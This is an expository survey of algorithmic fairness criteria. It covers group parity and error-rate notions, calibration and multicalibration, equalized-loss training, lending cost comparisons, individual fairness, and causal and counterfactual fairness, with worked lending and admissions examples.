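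### Equal approval rates

Statistical parity requires

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B).

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extend this parity to scores by requiring the same share of each group to score above the threshold, wherever a lender sets it. They link parity to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's approval rate is 72% of group A's, so an employer with these figures would not meet the rule.

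A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, compares only people who share some legitimate feature, such as their level of education. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) equates this version with equal benefit for people with equal claims, on the moral premise that a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone, whatever their group and whatever outcome follows. The premise is doubtful for loans, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than someone the lender refused.

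Since the formula leaves out *Y*, statistical parity doesn't depend on the labels, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it when the labels can't be trusted. When the labels are accurate, it can force wrong decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that if base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve 800 people in A and 500 in B. To approve 650 in each group, it would have to refuse 150 people in A who would repay and lend to 150 in B who would default.

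Statistical parity also controls how many members of a group succeed but not which ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that selects for "economics" in every group, although the most talented members of one group have gone into other subjects. An organisation could also deliberately choose unqualified people from a group and later cite their failures to justify discrimination, or favour one part of the group and exclude the rest.

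*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) replies that the poor choices come from random, careless or malicious selection, and that an organisation can avoid them by maximising its own utility subject to parity, which would lead it to pick the strongest candidates in each group. This is a good answer to carelessness, but it assumes that the organisation can recognise strong candidates in every group, which it cannot do in the economics example. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that practitioners can reduce the loss of utility by tolerating some disparity.

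### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the good outcome:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan (*Y* = 1) have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay (*Y* = 0), so that group makes no difference to the chance of approval among people with the same true outcome. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

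Both notions rely on the labels. In the earlier example of misrecorded repayments, only 450 of group B's 600 good borrowers were recorded as good. If a lender approves 90% of those 450 and none of the other 150, the true positive rate calculated from its records is 90%, but the real rate is 67.5%. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise choosing a reliable outcome to predict.

Equal opportunity ignores false positives. Makhlouf and colleagues construct an example where an employer satisfies it while hiring 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women. They also consider the opposite relaxation, which requires only equal false positive rates, and find it particularly suitable for police face recognition, where a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

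Corbett-Davies and Goel object more broadly that unequal error rates should be expected from accurate scores and a single standard. The two-score lender approves 720 of the 800 people in A who would repay (90%) but only 180 of the 500 such people in B (36%), even though it treats everyone with the same chance of repaying in the same way. The rates differ because they depend on how applicants are spread above and below the threshold as well as on where the threshold lies, a problem known as infra-marginality.

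To raise B's rate to 90%, this lender would have to approve 675 of the 800 applicants in B who scored 40%, and 405 of them would default. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4, these extra loans would lose 1,350 units, compared with the lender's total profit of 500. The defaulters would also pay fees and have worse credit records. The lender could instead lower A's rate to 36% by refusing 480 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, but this would help nobody in B.

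Hardt and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that equal opportunity moves the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the lender, which can do something about it. If the two-score lender could find information that separated the 320 people in B who scored 40% and would repay from the 480 who would not, it could approve the 320 and make money. Under a single threshold, it has less reason to look for that information. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about whether better information exists at a reasonable cost. When repayment depends on a later illness or redundancy, data available at the time of application cannot separate those who will repay from those who will not.

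Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and then apply one threshold to everyone. But they accept that a lender might use different thresholds to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that a college might do so because all its students benefit from a diverse class.

Equalized odds can also preserve a large gap between groups. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine an employer with nine jobs, 20 male applicants of whom 16 are qualified, and 20 female applicants of whom two are. Hiring eight qualified men and one qualified woman satisfies equalized odds, but may help perpetuate the difference in qualifications. They say it is controversial whether this is a fault, since a test for unfair decisions need not also remedy unequal circumstances.

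Equal misclassification compares all errors together:

P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* | *G* = B).

Equal overall accuracy is the broadest form of what *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) calls avoiding disparate mistreatment, the idea that no group should bear more than its share of a system's mistakes. Its weakness is that it counts all mistakes alike. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, an employer decides correctly on five of eight women and five of eight men, but rejects three qualified women and makes offers to three unqualified men. Zafar and colleagues therefore let the user choose which kind of error to equalise. For loans they suggest equalising the false negative rate, which is equivalent to equal opportunity.

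Makhlouf and colleagues also state that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy, but the loan table is a counterexample. In both groups, the lender is right about 90% of people who would repay and 80% of those who would default. A larger share of group A would repay, so the lender is right about 88% of A and 85% of B.

Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates only when someone can check whether past decisions were correct. When the labels are human judgements that nobody can verify, such as an admissions committee's decisions, they find equal approval rates more appealing.

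### What an approval or a score means

Predictive parity requires approved applicants to succeed equally often:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B).

The moral idea behind this criterion is that an approval should mean the same thing in every group. A lender can check the criterion despite selective labels if it correctly records the outcomes of approved applicants. The two-score lender meets it, since 90% of approved applicants in each group repay.

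The first lender fails, but this doesn't prove that it held group B to a lower standard, because infra-marginality affects this comparison too. If group A has many applicants far above the threshold, its approved members will repay more often on average even if the standard is identical. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) therefore compares people whose score is exactly at the threshold *t*, and requires E[*Y* | *S* = *t*, *G*] to be the same for each group. Neither version protects people whom the lender wrongly refuses, so a lender that approved only ten outstanding applicants from group B could pass.

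Calibration applies the same idea to every score *s*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B).

Many researchers also require this shared probability to equal *s*. If the labels are biased, a model can be calibrated to the recorded outcomes but still give people inaccurate scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibration is a weak guarantee even with accurate labels, because a lender can satisfy it while ignoring information that would help good applicants. Suppose the two-score lender ignored what it knew about individuals and scored everyone at their group's base rate, 80% for A and 50% for B. These scores would be calibrated, but at a threshold of 60%, the lender would approve everyone in A and reject everyone in B, including the 200 people with a 90% chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, which also ignores applicants' individual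 records.

Balance is the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. It requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group:

E[*S* | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A] = E[*S* | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B], for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The two-score lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, but people who would repay have an average score of 85% in group A and 58% in group B. People who would default have an average score of 60% in A and 42% in B. Calibration and balance nearly always conflict when base rates differ, for reasons explained in a later section.

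Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, argue against reading such gaps as discrimination. Suppose a forecaster predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, since nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. But they violate balance, because the sunny days had a forecast of an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second.

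The analogy is strong where outcomes are unpredictable, but weaker for lending, because a lender chooses how much to learn about its applicants. A low average score for good borrowers in one group may reflect the lender's lack of effort. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also worry about this neglect, and respond by strengthening calibration.

### Calibration across many overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and need not involve protected traits. One collection might include every group that four attributes can define, such as women under 30 who rent in a particular city. For each group and each score *v*, the average true probability among members with that score must be within a small tolerance α of *v*.

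The training method repeatedly looks for a violation and corrects it. Take the lender that scored everyone in group B at 50%. If 200 of them have steady jobs and repay 90% of the time, the method raises their scores by 40 points. It then lowers the scores of the remaining 800, who repay 40% of the time, by 10 points. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the scores and the true probabilities, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends.

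This also explains why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can start from any existing model and obtain a multicalibrated one that is at least as accurate, measured by squared error. The main difficulty is computational, because finding violations in a rich collection of groups is as hard as a well-known learning problem with no efficient general solution. Very small groups remain unprotected, because a few outcomes are not enough to distinguish a wrong score from luck. The method also uses the outcomes in the data as its standard, so it prevents a model from adding discrimination but does not remove discrimination already in the data.

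### Equal loss

Equalized loss compares how well the model predicts for each group:

*L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) = *L*<sub>B</sub>(*w*),

where *w* stands for the model's weights and *L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) is the average loss for group A. The idea is that a model should serve all groups equally well. With cross-entropy as the loss, the notion concerns the quality of the probabilities as well as the decisions, and with squared error it also covers numerical predictions such as grades. Both measure error against the recorded labels and so assume that these are correct.

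In the one-parameter example from the previous section, with losses of (*w* − 10)² for group A and (*w* − 20)² for group B, the equal-loss constraint holds only at *w* = 15, where both losses are 25. Ordinary training gives an average loss of 9.

Two groups can have equal losses even when the model errs in opposite directions for them. At *w* = 15, the model's value is 5 too high for group A and 5 too low for group B. If the value determined the size of a loan, A's members would get too much and B's too little. A developer who equalises losses therefore still needs to check the direction of the errors.

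Equalising can also make everyone worse off. Suppose group B's outcomes are harder to predict, so that its loss is (*w* − 20)² + 200. At B's ideal value, *w* = 20, the losses are 100 for A and 200 for B. They are equal only at *w* = 25, where both are 225. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with bounded group loss, which minimises the average loss subject to

*L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) ≤ ζ and *L*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) ≤ ζ,

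where ζ is the highest loss that anyone should have to accept. With ζ = 225, training would choose *w* = 15, which gives B a loss of 225 and A a loss of only 25. If no model can meet the bound for some group, Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that developers need more data or better features for that group.

The two notions are often closer than this example suggests. Khalili and colleagues allow the two groups' losses to differ by up to a tolerance γ. They prove that if some model keeps both losses below γ, the best model under their constraint has a loss of at most γ for one group and at most 2γ for the other.

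### Training a model under equalized loss

Khalili and colleagues solve the problem

minimise *L*(*w*) subject to −γ ≤ *L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) − *L*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) ≤ γ,

where *L*(*w*) is the average loss over everyone. The difficulty is that it isn't convex. In a convex problem, the loss is bowl-shaped and any point between two permitted solutions is also permitted, so standard software can find the best solution reliably. Each group's loss is convex for common linear models, but the difference between two bowls may not be a bowl. For example, *x*² and 2*x*² − *x* are both convex, and their difference is *x* − *x*², which is a dome. It equals zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 but not between them, so the equal-loss solutions are two isolated points. (In the one-parameter example the squares cancel out, and the difficulty does not arise.)

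Their algorithm replaces the equality with a ceiling λ on one group's loss and solves

minimise *L*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) subject to *L*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) ≤ λ,

which is convex. If B's loss comes out above λ, the ceiling was too strict for A, and the algorithm raises it. If B's loss comes out below λ, the algorithm lowers it. Each round halves the range in which the right ceiling can lie, a procedure called bisection.

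In the original one-parameter example, the range for λ runs from 0, A's lowest possible loss, to 100, A's loss at B's ideal value. The first ceiling is 50, which gives *w* ≈ 17.1 and a loss of about 8.6 for B. Because B's loss is below 50, the next ceiling is 25, which gives *w* = 15 and a loss of 25 for both groups. The search rarely finds the answer this quickly, but narrowing a range of 100 to less than 0.01 takes only 14 rounds. When γ is above zero, the algorithm runs the search once for a gap of γ and once for −γ, and keeps the model with the lower average loss.

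Khalili and colleagues prove that this finds the best possible solution if the losses are strictly convex and if each group's loss, under the model that suits that group best, is no higher than the other group's. The second condition rules out cases like the one in which equalising raised both losses to 225. Their faster method trains an ordinary model on everyone and another on the worse-off group alone, then searches along the straight line between the two sets of weights until the gap between the groups' losses is small enough. The result is usually not optimal, but its average loss is never higher than the worse-off group's loss under the ordinary model. For neural networks, whose loss isn't convex, a developer can train normally and then apply either method to the last layer.

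They tested both methods on two datasets, with five random splits of each into training and test data. In the first, a linear model predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades, for 18,285 White and 1,282 Black students. In the second, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using about 42,000 records of which 4,585 belonged to Black people. They compared three existing approaches: a penalty that grows with the gap, a linear approximation of the constraint, and FairBatch, which samples more training examples from the group with the higher loss. With γ = 0, the average results on test data were:

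| Method | Law school: loss | Law school: gap | Income: loss | Income: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 0.919 | 0.070 | 0.352 | 0.034 |
| Line search | 0.952 | 0.093 | 0.352 | 0.028 |
| Penalty | 0.925 | 0.162 | 0.559 | 0.009 |
| Linear approximation | 0.909 | 0.269 | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| FairBatch | 0.812 | 0.286 | 1.572 | 0.619 |

Bisection came closest to equal losses on the law school data. On the income data, the penalty produced a smaller gap than bisection, but its loss was 59% higher. Khalili and colleagues found that the linear approximation balanced loss and gap about as well as the new methods on the income data. Even bisection left some gap, because a model with equal losses on its training data won't have exactly equal losses on new people. Relaxing γ to 0.1 on the law school data lowered bisection's loss by 7% and raised its gap to 0.135.

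These experiments show that the algorithm can largely enforce the constraint, but not that equal loss leads to fairer admissions. The law school grades exist only for students who had already been admitted. Khalili and colleagues do not claim that equalized loss is better than other notions of fairness.

### Changing the data, the training or the output

Developers can intervene at three points. One is pre-processing, which changes the data, for instance by removing features or giving some examples more weight. In the one-parameter example, weighting the groups equally happens to give the same *w* as the equal-loss constraint, but in general equal weighting does not guarantee any particular notion of fairness.

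In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a constraint, as the bisection algorithm does. Constraints on error rates are also non-convex, and Zafar and colleagues replace them with an approximation. For equal misclassification, they require

(1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*) × min(0, *y d*(*x*))

to be close to zero, where the sum runs over *N* training examples, *z* is 0 or 1 according to group, *z̄* is its average, *y* is +1 or −1 according to the label, and *d*(*x*) is the signed distance from the model's decision boundary. The last term is zero for a correct prediction and more negative the further the model is on the wrong side. The sum is therefore near zero when both groups have similar average errors by this measure, although they may still have different numbers of errors. The developer needs group membership only during training, and the finished model can be blind.

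Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group. It takes little computation, and Hardt and colleagues prove that its decisions are nearly optimal under equal opportunity or equalized odds if the original scores were nearly optimal. But the decision-maker must know each applicant's group. Zafar and colleagues point out that this information may be unavailable, and that laws against disparate treatment may forbid its use.

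### What each notion would cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied post-processing to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, in a sample that recorded people as Asian, White, Hispanic or Black. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender made money by lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponded to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. Hardt and colleagues calculated the most profitable rule that satisfied each notion of fairness.

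| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each group, where 82% of people with that score do not default | 100% |
| Blindness | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group, giving equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two for each group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | One for each group, giving equal approval rates | 69.8% |

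Blindness barely reduced the lender's profit and did little for Black borrowers. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people under both blindness and maximum profit, but more likely under statistical parity. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021), which used similar data on 133,165 White and 18,274 Black people, also concludes that selecting applicants by these scores discriminates against Black people.

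Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were less informative about minority borrowers. When a lender lowers a group's threshold, it approves more people who will repay and more who will default. The less informative the score, the more defaulters the lender must accept for each additional borrower who repays. Equalized odds requires the same two error rates in every group, so the lender has to give up some accuracy in the other groups to match the error rates it can achieve in the group with the least informative scores.

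It does so with the lottery, in which people above a group's upper threshold always qualify, people below its lower threshold never do, and everyone in between has the same chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that applicants with very different scores can have the same chance, and proposes a lottery in which the chance rises with the score. Under this lottery, on a rescaled version of the credit scores, a White applicant with a score of 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25, depending on the variant. The decisions still satisfied equalized odds.

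The profit figures depend on assumptions about lending. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account, which about 18% of people at the cut-off score had, because it made the difference between their two notions of fairness easier to see. The chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%, so a real lender's costs could be quite different. The order of the rules still follows partly from the constraints. Equalized odds requires everything that equal opportunity does, so it can never be more profitable.

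Hardt and colleagues also prove that no test using only group, score and outcome can distinguish between two scenarios. In one, a score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that merely reveals group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but the two scenarios can produce the same statistics. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

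## Fairness to individuals and causal notions of fairness

Group notions of fairness compare averages, so meeting them guarantees nothing for a particular applicant. A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still refuse one borrower while approving another with an almost identical record. *Fairness Through Awareness* instead proposes that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar decisions. Causal notions of fairness compare the decision a person receives with the one they would have received if they had belonged to another group.

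### Similar people, similar decisions

Individual fairness starts from a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people. It is 0 if the decision-maker should regard them as identical and 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. The rule is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each possible decision for person *x*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* is simply the gap between two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast the decision may change as people become less alike.

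Suppose a college measures distance as the difference in test scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants who score 61 and 62 are then 0.05 apart, so their chances of admission may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A fixed threshold of 62 breaks this rule because it rejects the first applicant and admits the second. The college could instead reject everyone below 52, admit everyone above 72, and raise the chance of admission by 5 percentage points for each mark in between. A lottery with equal chances for all would also satisfy the rule. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the decision-maker chooses the policy it likes best among those that satisfy the rule. Standard software can find this policy efficiently.

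If the distance is biased, the rule can allow discrimination and prevent a college from correcting it. Suppose the test understates the ability of everyone in group B by 10 marks. Two equally able applicants score 70 in group A and 60 in group B, and the college admits them with chances of 90% and 40%. The distance between them is 0.5, so this gap is the largest the rule allows. If the college corrected the error by adding 10 marks to group B's scores, it would break the rule, because an applicant with an original score of 60 would have a 90% chance in group B but only a 40% chance in group A.

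*Fairness Through Awareness* acknowledges that justifying a distance is among the hardest parts of its proposal. It suggests that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply the distance, which should be public and open to revision. Credit scores and combinations of grades and test scores already serve informally as distances, and some colleges adjust theirs by adding points for disadvantaged students. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) agrees that an outside body should set the distance, but points out that this leaves open what "similar" means. If experts can judge only a sample of pairs, no method can guarantee that the rule holds for every pair, so *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) offers a weaker guarantee.

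Even with a good measure of distance between individuals, treating similar people alike may not protect a group from discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives the example of a lender that shows one loan advert to people with high credit scores and a less generous one to people with low scores. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 majority members have low scores. A hostile lender could replace the less generous advert with an offensive one, driving away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority while still treating similar people identically.

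### Causal diagrams

In Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, very different scores produce the same statistics. This suggests that a test of fairness sometimes needs information about what causes what. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) expresses that information in causal diagrams.

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows pointing to it and from unrecorded background factors.

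Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. The diagram is

race → red car ← aggression → accidents.

Let *G* be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and let *U* be aggression. Suppose the taste for red cars is *X* = *G* + *U* and accidents are *Y* = *U*. If the groups are equal in size and *U* has a variance of 1, a regression of accidents on *X* alone gives *X* a weight of 0.8, so it predicts 0.8 more accidents for a member of the group than for an equally aggressive driver outside it. Hiding race from the model creates the discrimination in this case, because a regression that also receives *G* learns *X* − *G*, which equals *U*, and predicts the same number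 of accidents for both drivers.

The diagram also lets us distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. A red car is evidence of an aggressive driver, but repainting a car red does not make its driver aggressive. To represent an intervention, we replace the variable's equation with a fixed value, which removes the arrows pointing to that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged.

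### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction *Ŷ* counterfactually fair if, for a person with features *x* in group A,

P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←A</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←B</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

for every value *y*, and likewise for people in group B. The subscript means that we set the person's group by intervention and let the consequences follow. Unlike a blind model, which only ignores the group column, a counterfactually fair one must also be unaffected by whatever group membership did to the other features.

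Their main example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect all three. In one version of their model, each equation has the form

LSAT = *b* + *w*<sub>R</sub> × race + *w*<sub>S</sub> × sex + ε,

where ε is a background factor unrelated to race or sex. Finding out how a student would have scored as a member of another race takes three steps. To illustrate them, suppose that the average LSAT score is 36 in group A and 30 in group B, and that a student in group B scored 34 (these numbers are invented, and leave out sex).

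1. Abduction works back from the evidence to the background factor. The student scored 4 above the group's average, so ε = 4.
2. Action changes the student's group to A and leaves ε as it was.
3. Prediction runs the equations forward again. The student would have scored 36 + 4 = 40.

A model that uses the LSAT score itself would give this student a different prediction in the imagined world, so it isn't counterfactually fair. A model that uses only ε would see 4 in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues therefore predicted earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and trained a model on what was left over. Another version assumes that an unobserved quantity, the student's knowledge, influences all three results, and bases its prediction on an estimate of that. They tested the models on a fifth of the data:

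| Model | Inputs | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, earlier grades, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Blind | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Background factors | The part of earlier grades and LSAT that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |
| Knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair models had 5% and 6% more error than the full one. Whether this makes them worse is debatable, since the test measures error against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues themselves consider biased. When they simulated the students with a different race or sex, the predictions of the full and blind models shifted with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on the scores. The simulation relied on their own diagram, so it cannot show whether the diagram is correct.

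Counterfactual fairness offers one way to define distance, by treating two students as alike if their background factors are alike. But the developer has to use each applicant's race to calculate those factors, and a score of 34 then counts for more in one group than in the other. In the United States, this could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

### Berkeley and the choice of department

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership, including effects that many people would accept. The standard example is the Berkeley case from the first section, the statistician Peter Bickel's analysis of 1973 admissions, in which women did worse than men overall but slightly better within departments. The diagram has two paths from sex to admission:

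sex → admission, and sex → department → admission.

Invented figures for two departments reproduce the pattern:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the less selective department | 800 | 200 |
| Admitted there | 60% | 62% |
| Applicants to the more selective department | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted there | 20% | 22% |
| **Admitted overall** | **52%** | **30%** |

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if group membership influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path from the protected trait reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only the direct path matters, and it favours women by 2 percentage points. Otherwise the path through department counts too, and women are 22 points behind.

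*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness in this setting implies statistical parity if the variables have no hidden common causes. A university with these figures would therefore fail the test for counterfactual fairness no matter how fairly each department behaved.

Path-specific fairness lets the user choose which paths count. If Π is the set of unfair paths, it requires

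E[*Ŷ*<sub>Π, *G*←*g*</sub> | *X*] = E[*Ŷ* | *X*]

for every group *g*, where the subscript means that we change the person's group along the paths in Π and keep their actual group along all the others. Take a woman who applied to the more selective department, where her chance was 22%. If Π contains only the direct path, we keep her department and change only the sex that the committee sees, which gives 20%. If Π contains both paths, we must also consider that as a man she might have applied to the other department and had a 60% chance.

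The data cannot determine which paths belong in Π. Kusner and colleagues judge the Berkeley gap acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicants' control. Someone could reasonably disagree if they thought that schools had steered girls away from subjects with more places, or that the university gave too few places to the subjects women chose. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) presents such deliberate judgements as central to the method. To use the diagram, people must at least say which effect they object to, which comparing admission rates does not require.

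### Race as a cause

Some statisticians reject the idea that race can be a cause, on the principle of "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can assign a drug but not a race, and it is unclear what changing somebody's race would involve, including whether the imagined person would have the same parents or grow up in the same neighbourhood.

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers have randomly varied the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) calls the objection a "zombie" and repeats a remark that many who make it have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that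 race affects SAT scores. That remark questions the critics' motives but does not answer their argument.

The experiments with names are a good reply for questions about how a decision-maker treats applicants. They help less with the law-school diagram, where the arrow from race to LSAT score stands for a lifetime of schooling, income and other people's behaviour. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that do not depend on imagined interventions of this kind, and finds on the same law-school data that these criteria can lead to a different choice of model.

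Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on a proxy, such as a name, instead of on race. Suppose that employers' prejudice reduces the income of people with certain names by 2 units. Let *P* be 1 for those names and 0 for others, so that income = −2*P* + other causes. A lender's score of

income + 2*P*

does not change if we intervene on the name, because the two effects cancel. Here too the model needs the sensitive information in order to remove its influence. The method deals only with the chosen proxy, and any effect of race that bypasses it remains.

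### Whether anyone can know the diagram

Kusner and colleagues concede that data could not confirm the equations behind a counterfactual even if researchers could experiment on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Silva gives an example that applies directly to the law-school method. Suppose a developer scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy statistical parity. Whether they are also counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's result in one group and the result the same person would have had in the other.

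If ρ is 1, a student 2 standard deviations above group B's average would also have been 2 above group A's average if they had belonged to group A. If ρ is 0.5, such students would on average have been only 1 above group A's average, with wide variation between them. Nobody observes the same person in both groups, so no experiment can reveal ρ. The law-school equations give each student a single ε that applies in both worlds, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1.

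Another difficulty is that the survey covers only students whom law schools had admitted. If the schools held one group to a higher standard, its enrolled students would tend to have higher values of the background factors, but the model assumes that these factors are unrelated to race. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important in causal modelling and says that critics could have taken the point further.

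The defenders recommend treating a causal diagram as a guess that may need revision. If experts disagree, a developer can require predictions to be approximately fair under several diagrams at once. A more cautious option is to use only features that the protected trait cannot have influenced, which requires far fewer assumptions. The law-school data had no such features, and most lenders and colleges probably have few.

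### When the disadvantage continues

Silva discusses an objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine a law-school applicant whose disability halves her study time. They argue that if she gets an average score, counterfactual fairness would treat her like an average applicant without the disability, although she is clearly exceptional.

Silva replies that a fair prediction can use the scores a person would get both with and without the disability. Suppose two applicants each score 70, one of them is disabled, and the disability lowers a score by 10 marks. The disabled applicant would score 70 with the disability and 80 without it, while the other would score 60 and 70. Averaging each applicant's two scores gives 75 for the disabled applicant and 65 for the other, so the prediction distinguishes between them. This answers the objection if the size of the effect is known.

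Silva considers a different objection stronger, which is that a loan based on a counterfactually fair prediction may not help the applicant. If a business owner is likely to lose customers because of local prejudice, the prediction discounts that prejudice, but the customers will still stay away and the owner may be left with a debt. Silva suggests that lenders can screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and that governments or charities could carry part of the risk. In making the second suggestion, Silva concedes that a fair prediction is not enough to protect the borrower.

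### Fair policies that are worse for every stated aim

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what happens to applicants when a college enforces these notions. They simulate 100,000 applicants for places that half of them can have. A third belong to a group that the college would like to admit more of. Race affects educational opportunities *E*, which average 1 in the larger group and 0 in the target group. These affect academic preparation *M* and the test score *T*:

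*M* = *E* + noise,
*T* = 50 + 4*E* + 4*M* + *EM* + 7 × noise.

An admitted student with preparation *M* graduates with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*M*</sup>), which is 73% at the larger group's average preparation and 50% at the target group's. The college sees only race and test score. The value it places on admitting a student is the student's chance of graduating, plus 0.25 if the student is from the target group.

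Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy for this college under each of several causal notions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. Anyone who values graduation and doesn't object to diversity would prefer the alternative. Economists call a policy Pareto dominated when such an alternative exists.

Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because the only way to satisfy it was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. The same was true of path-specific fairness when the unfair path ran from race through opportunities to the test score, bypassing preparation. To see why, suppose there are only two scores, high and low, and high scorers in group A have the highest chance of admission, say 80%. If they had belonged to group B, some would have scored high and others low,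 so fairness requires the chances of high and low scorers in B to average 80% too. Neither chance can be above 80%, so both must be 80%. Low scorers in A must have the same average chance as they would have had in B, which is also 80%. Everyone must therefore have the same chance, and the number of places sets its actual value at 50%.

The college could easily improve on the lottery. If it admitted the half of each group with the highest test scores, the racial mix would stay the same and more of its students would graduate. It could then give up a few of those extra graduates to admit more of the target group, and still do better than the lottery on both graduation and diversity.

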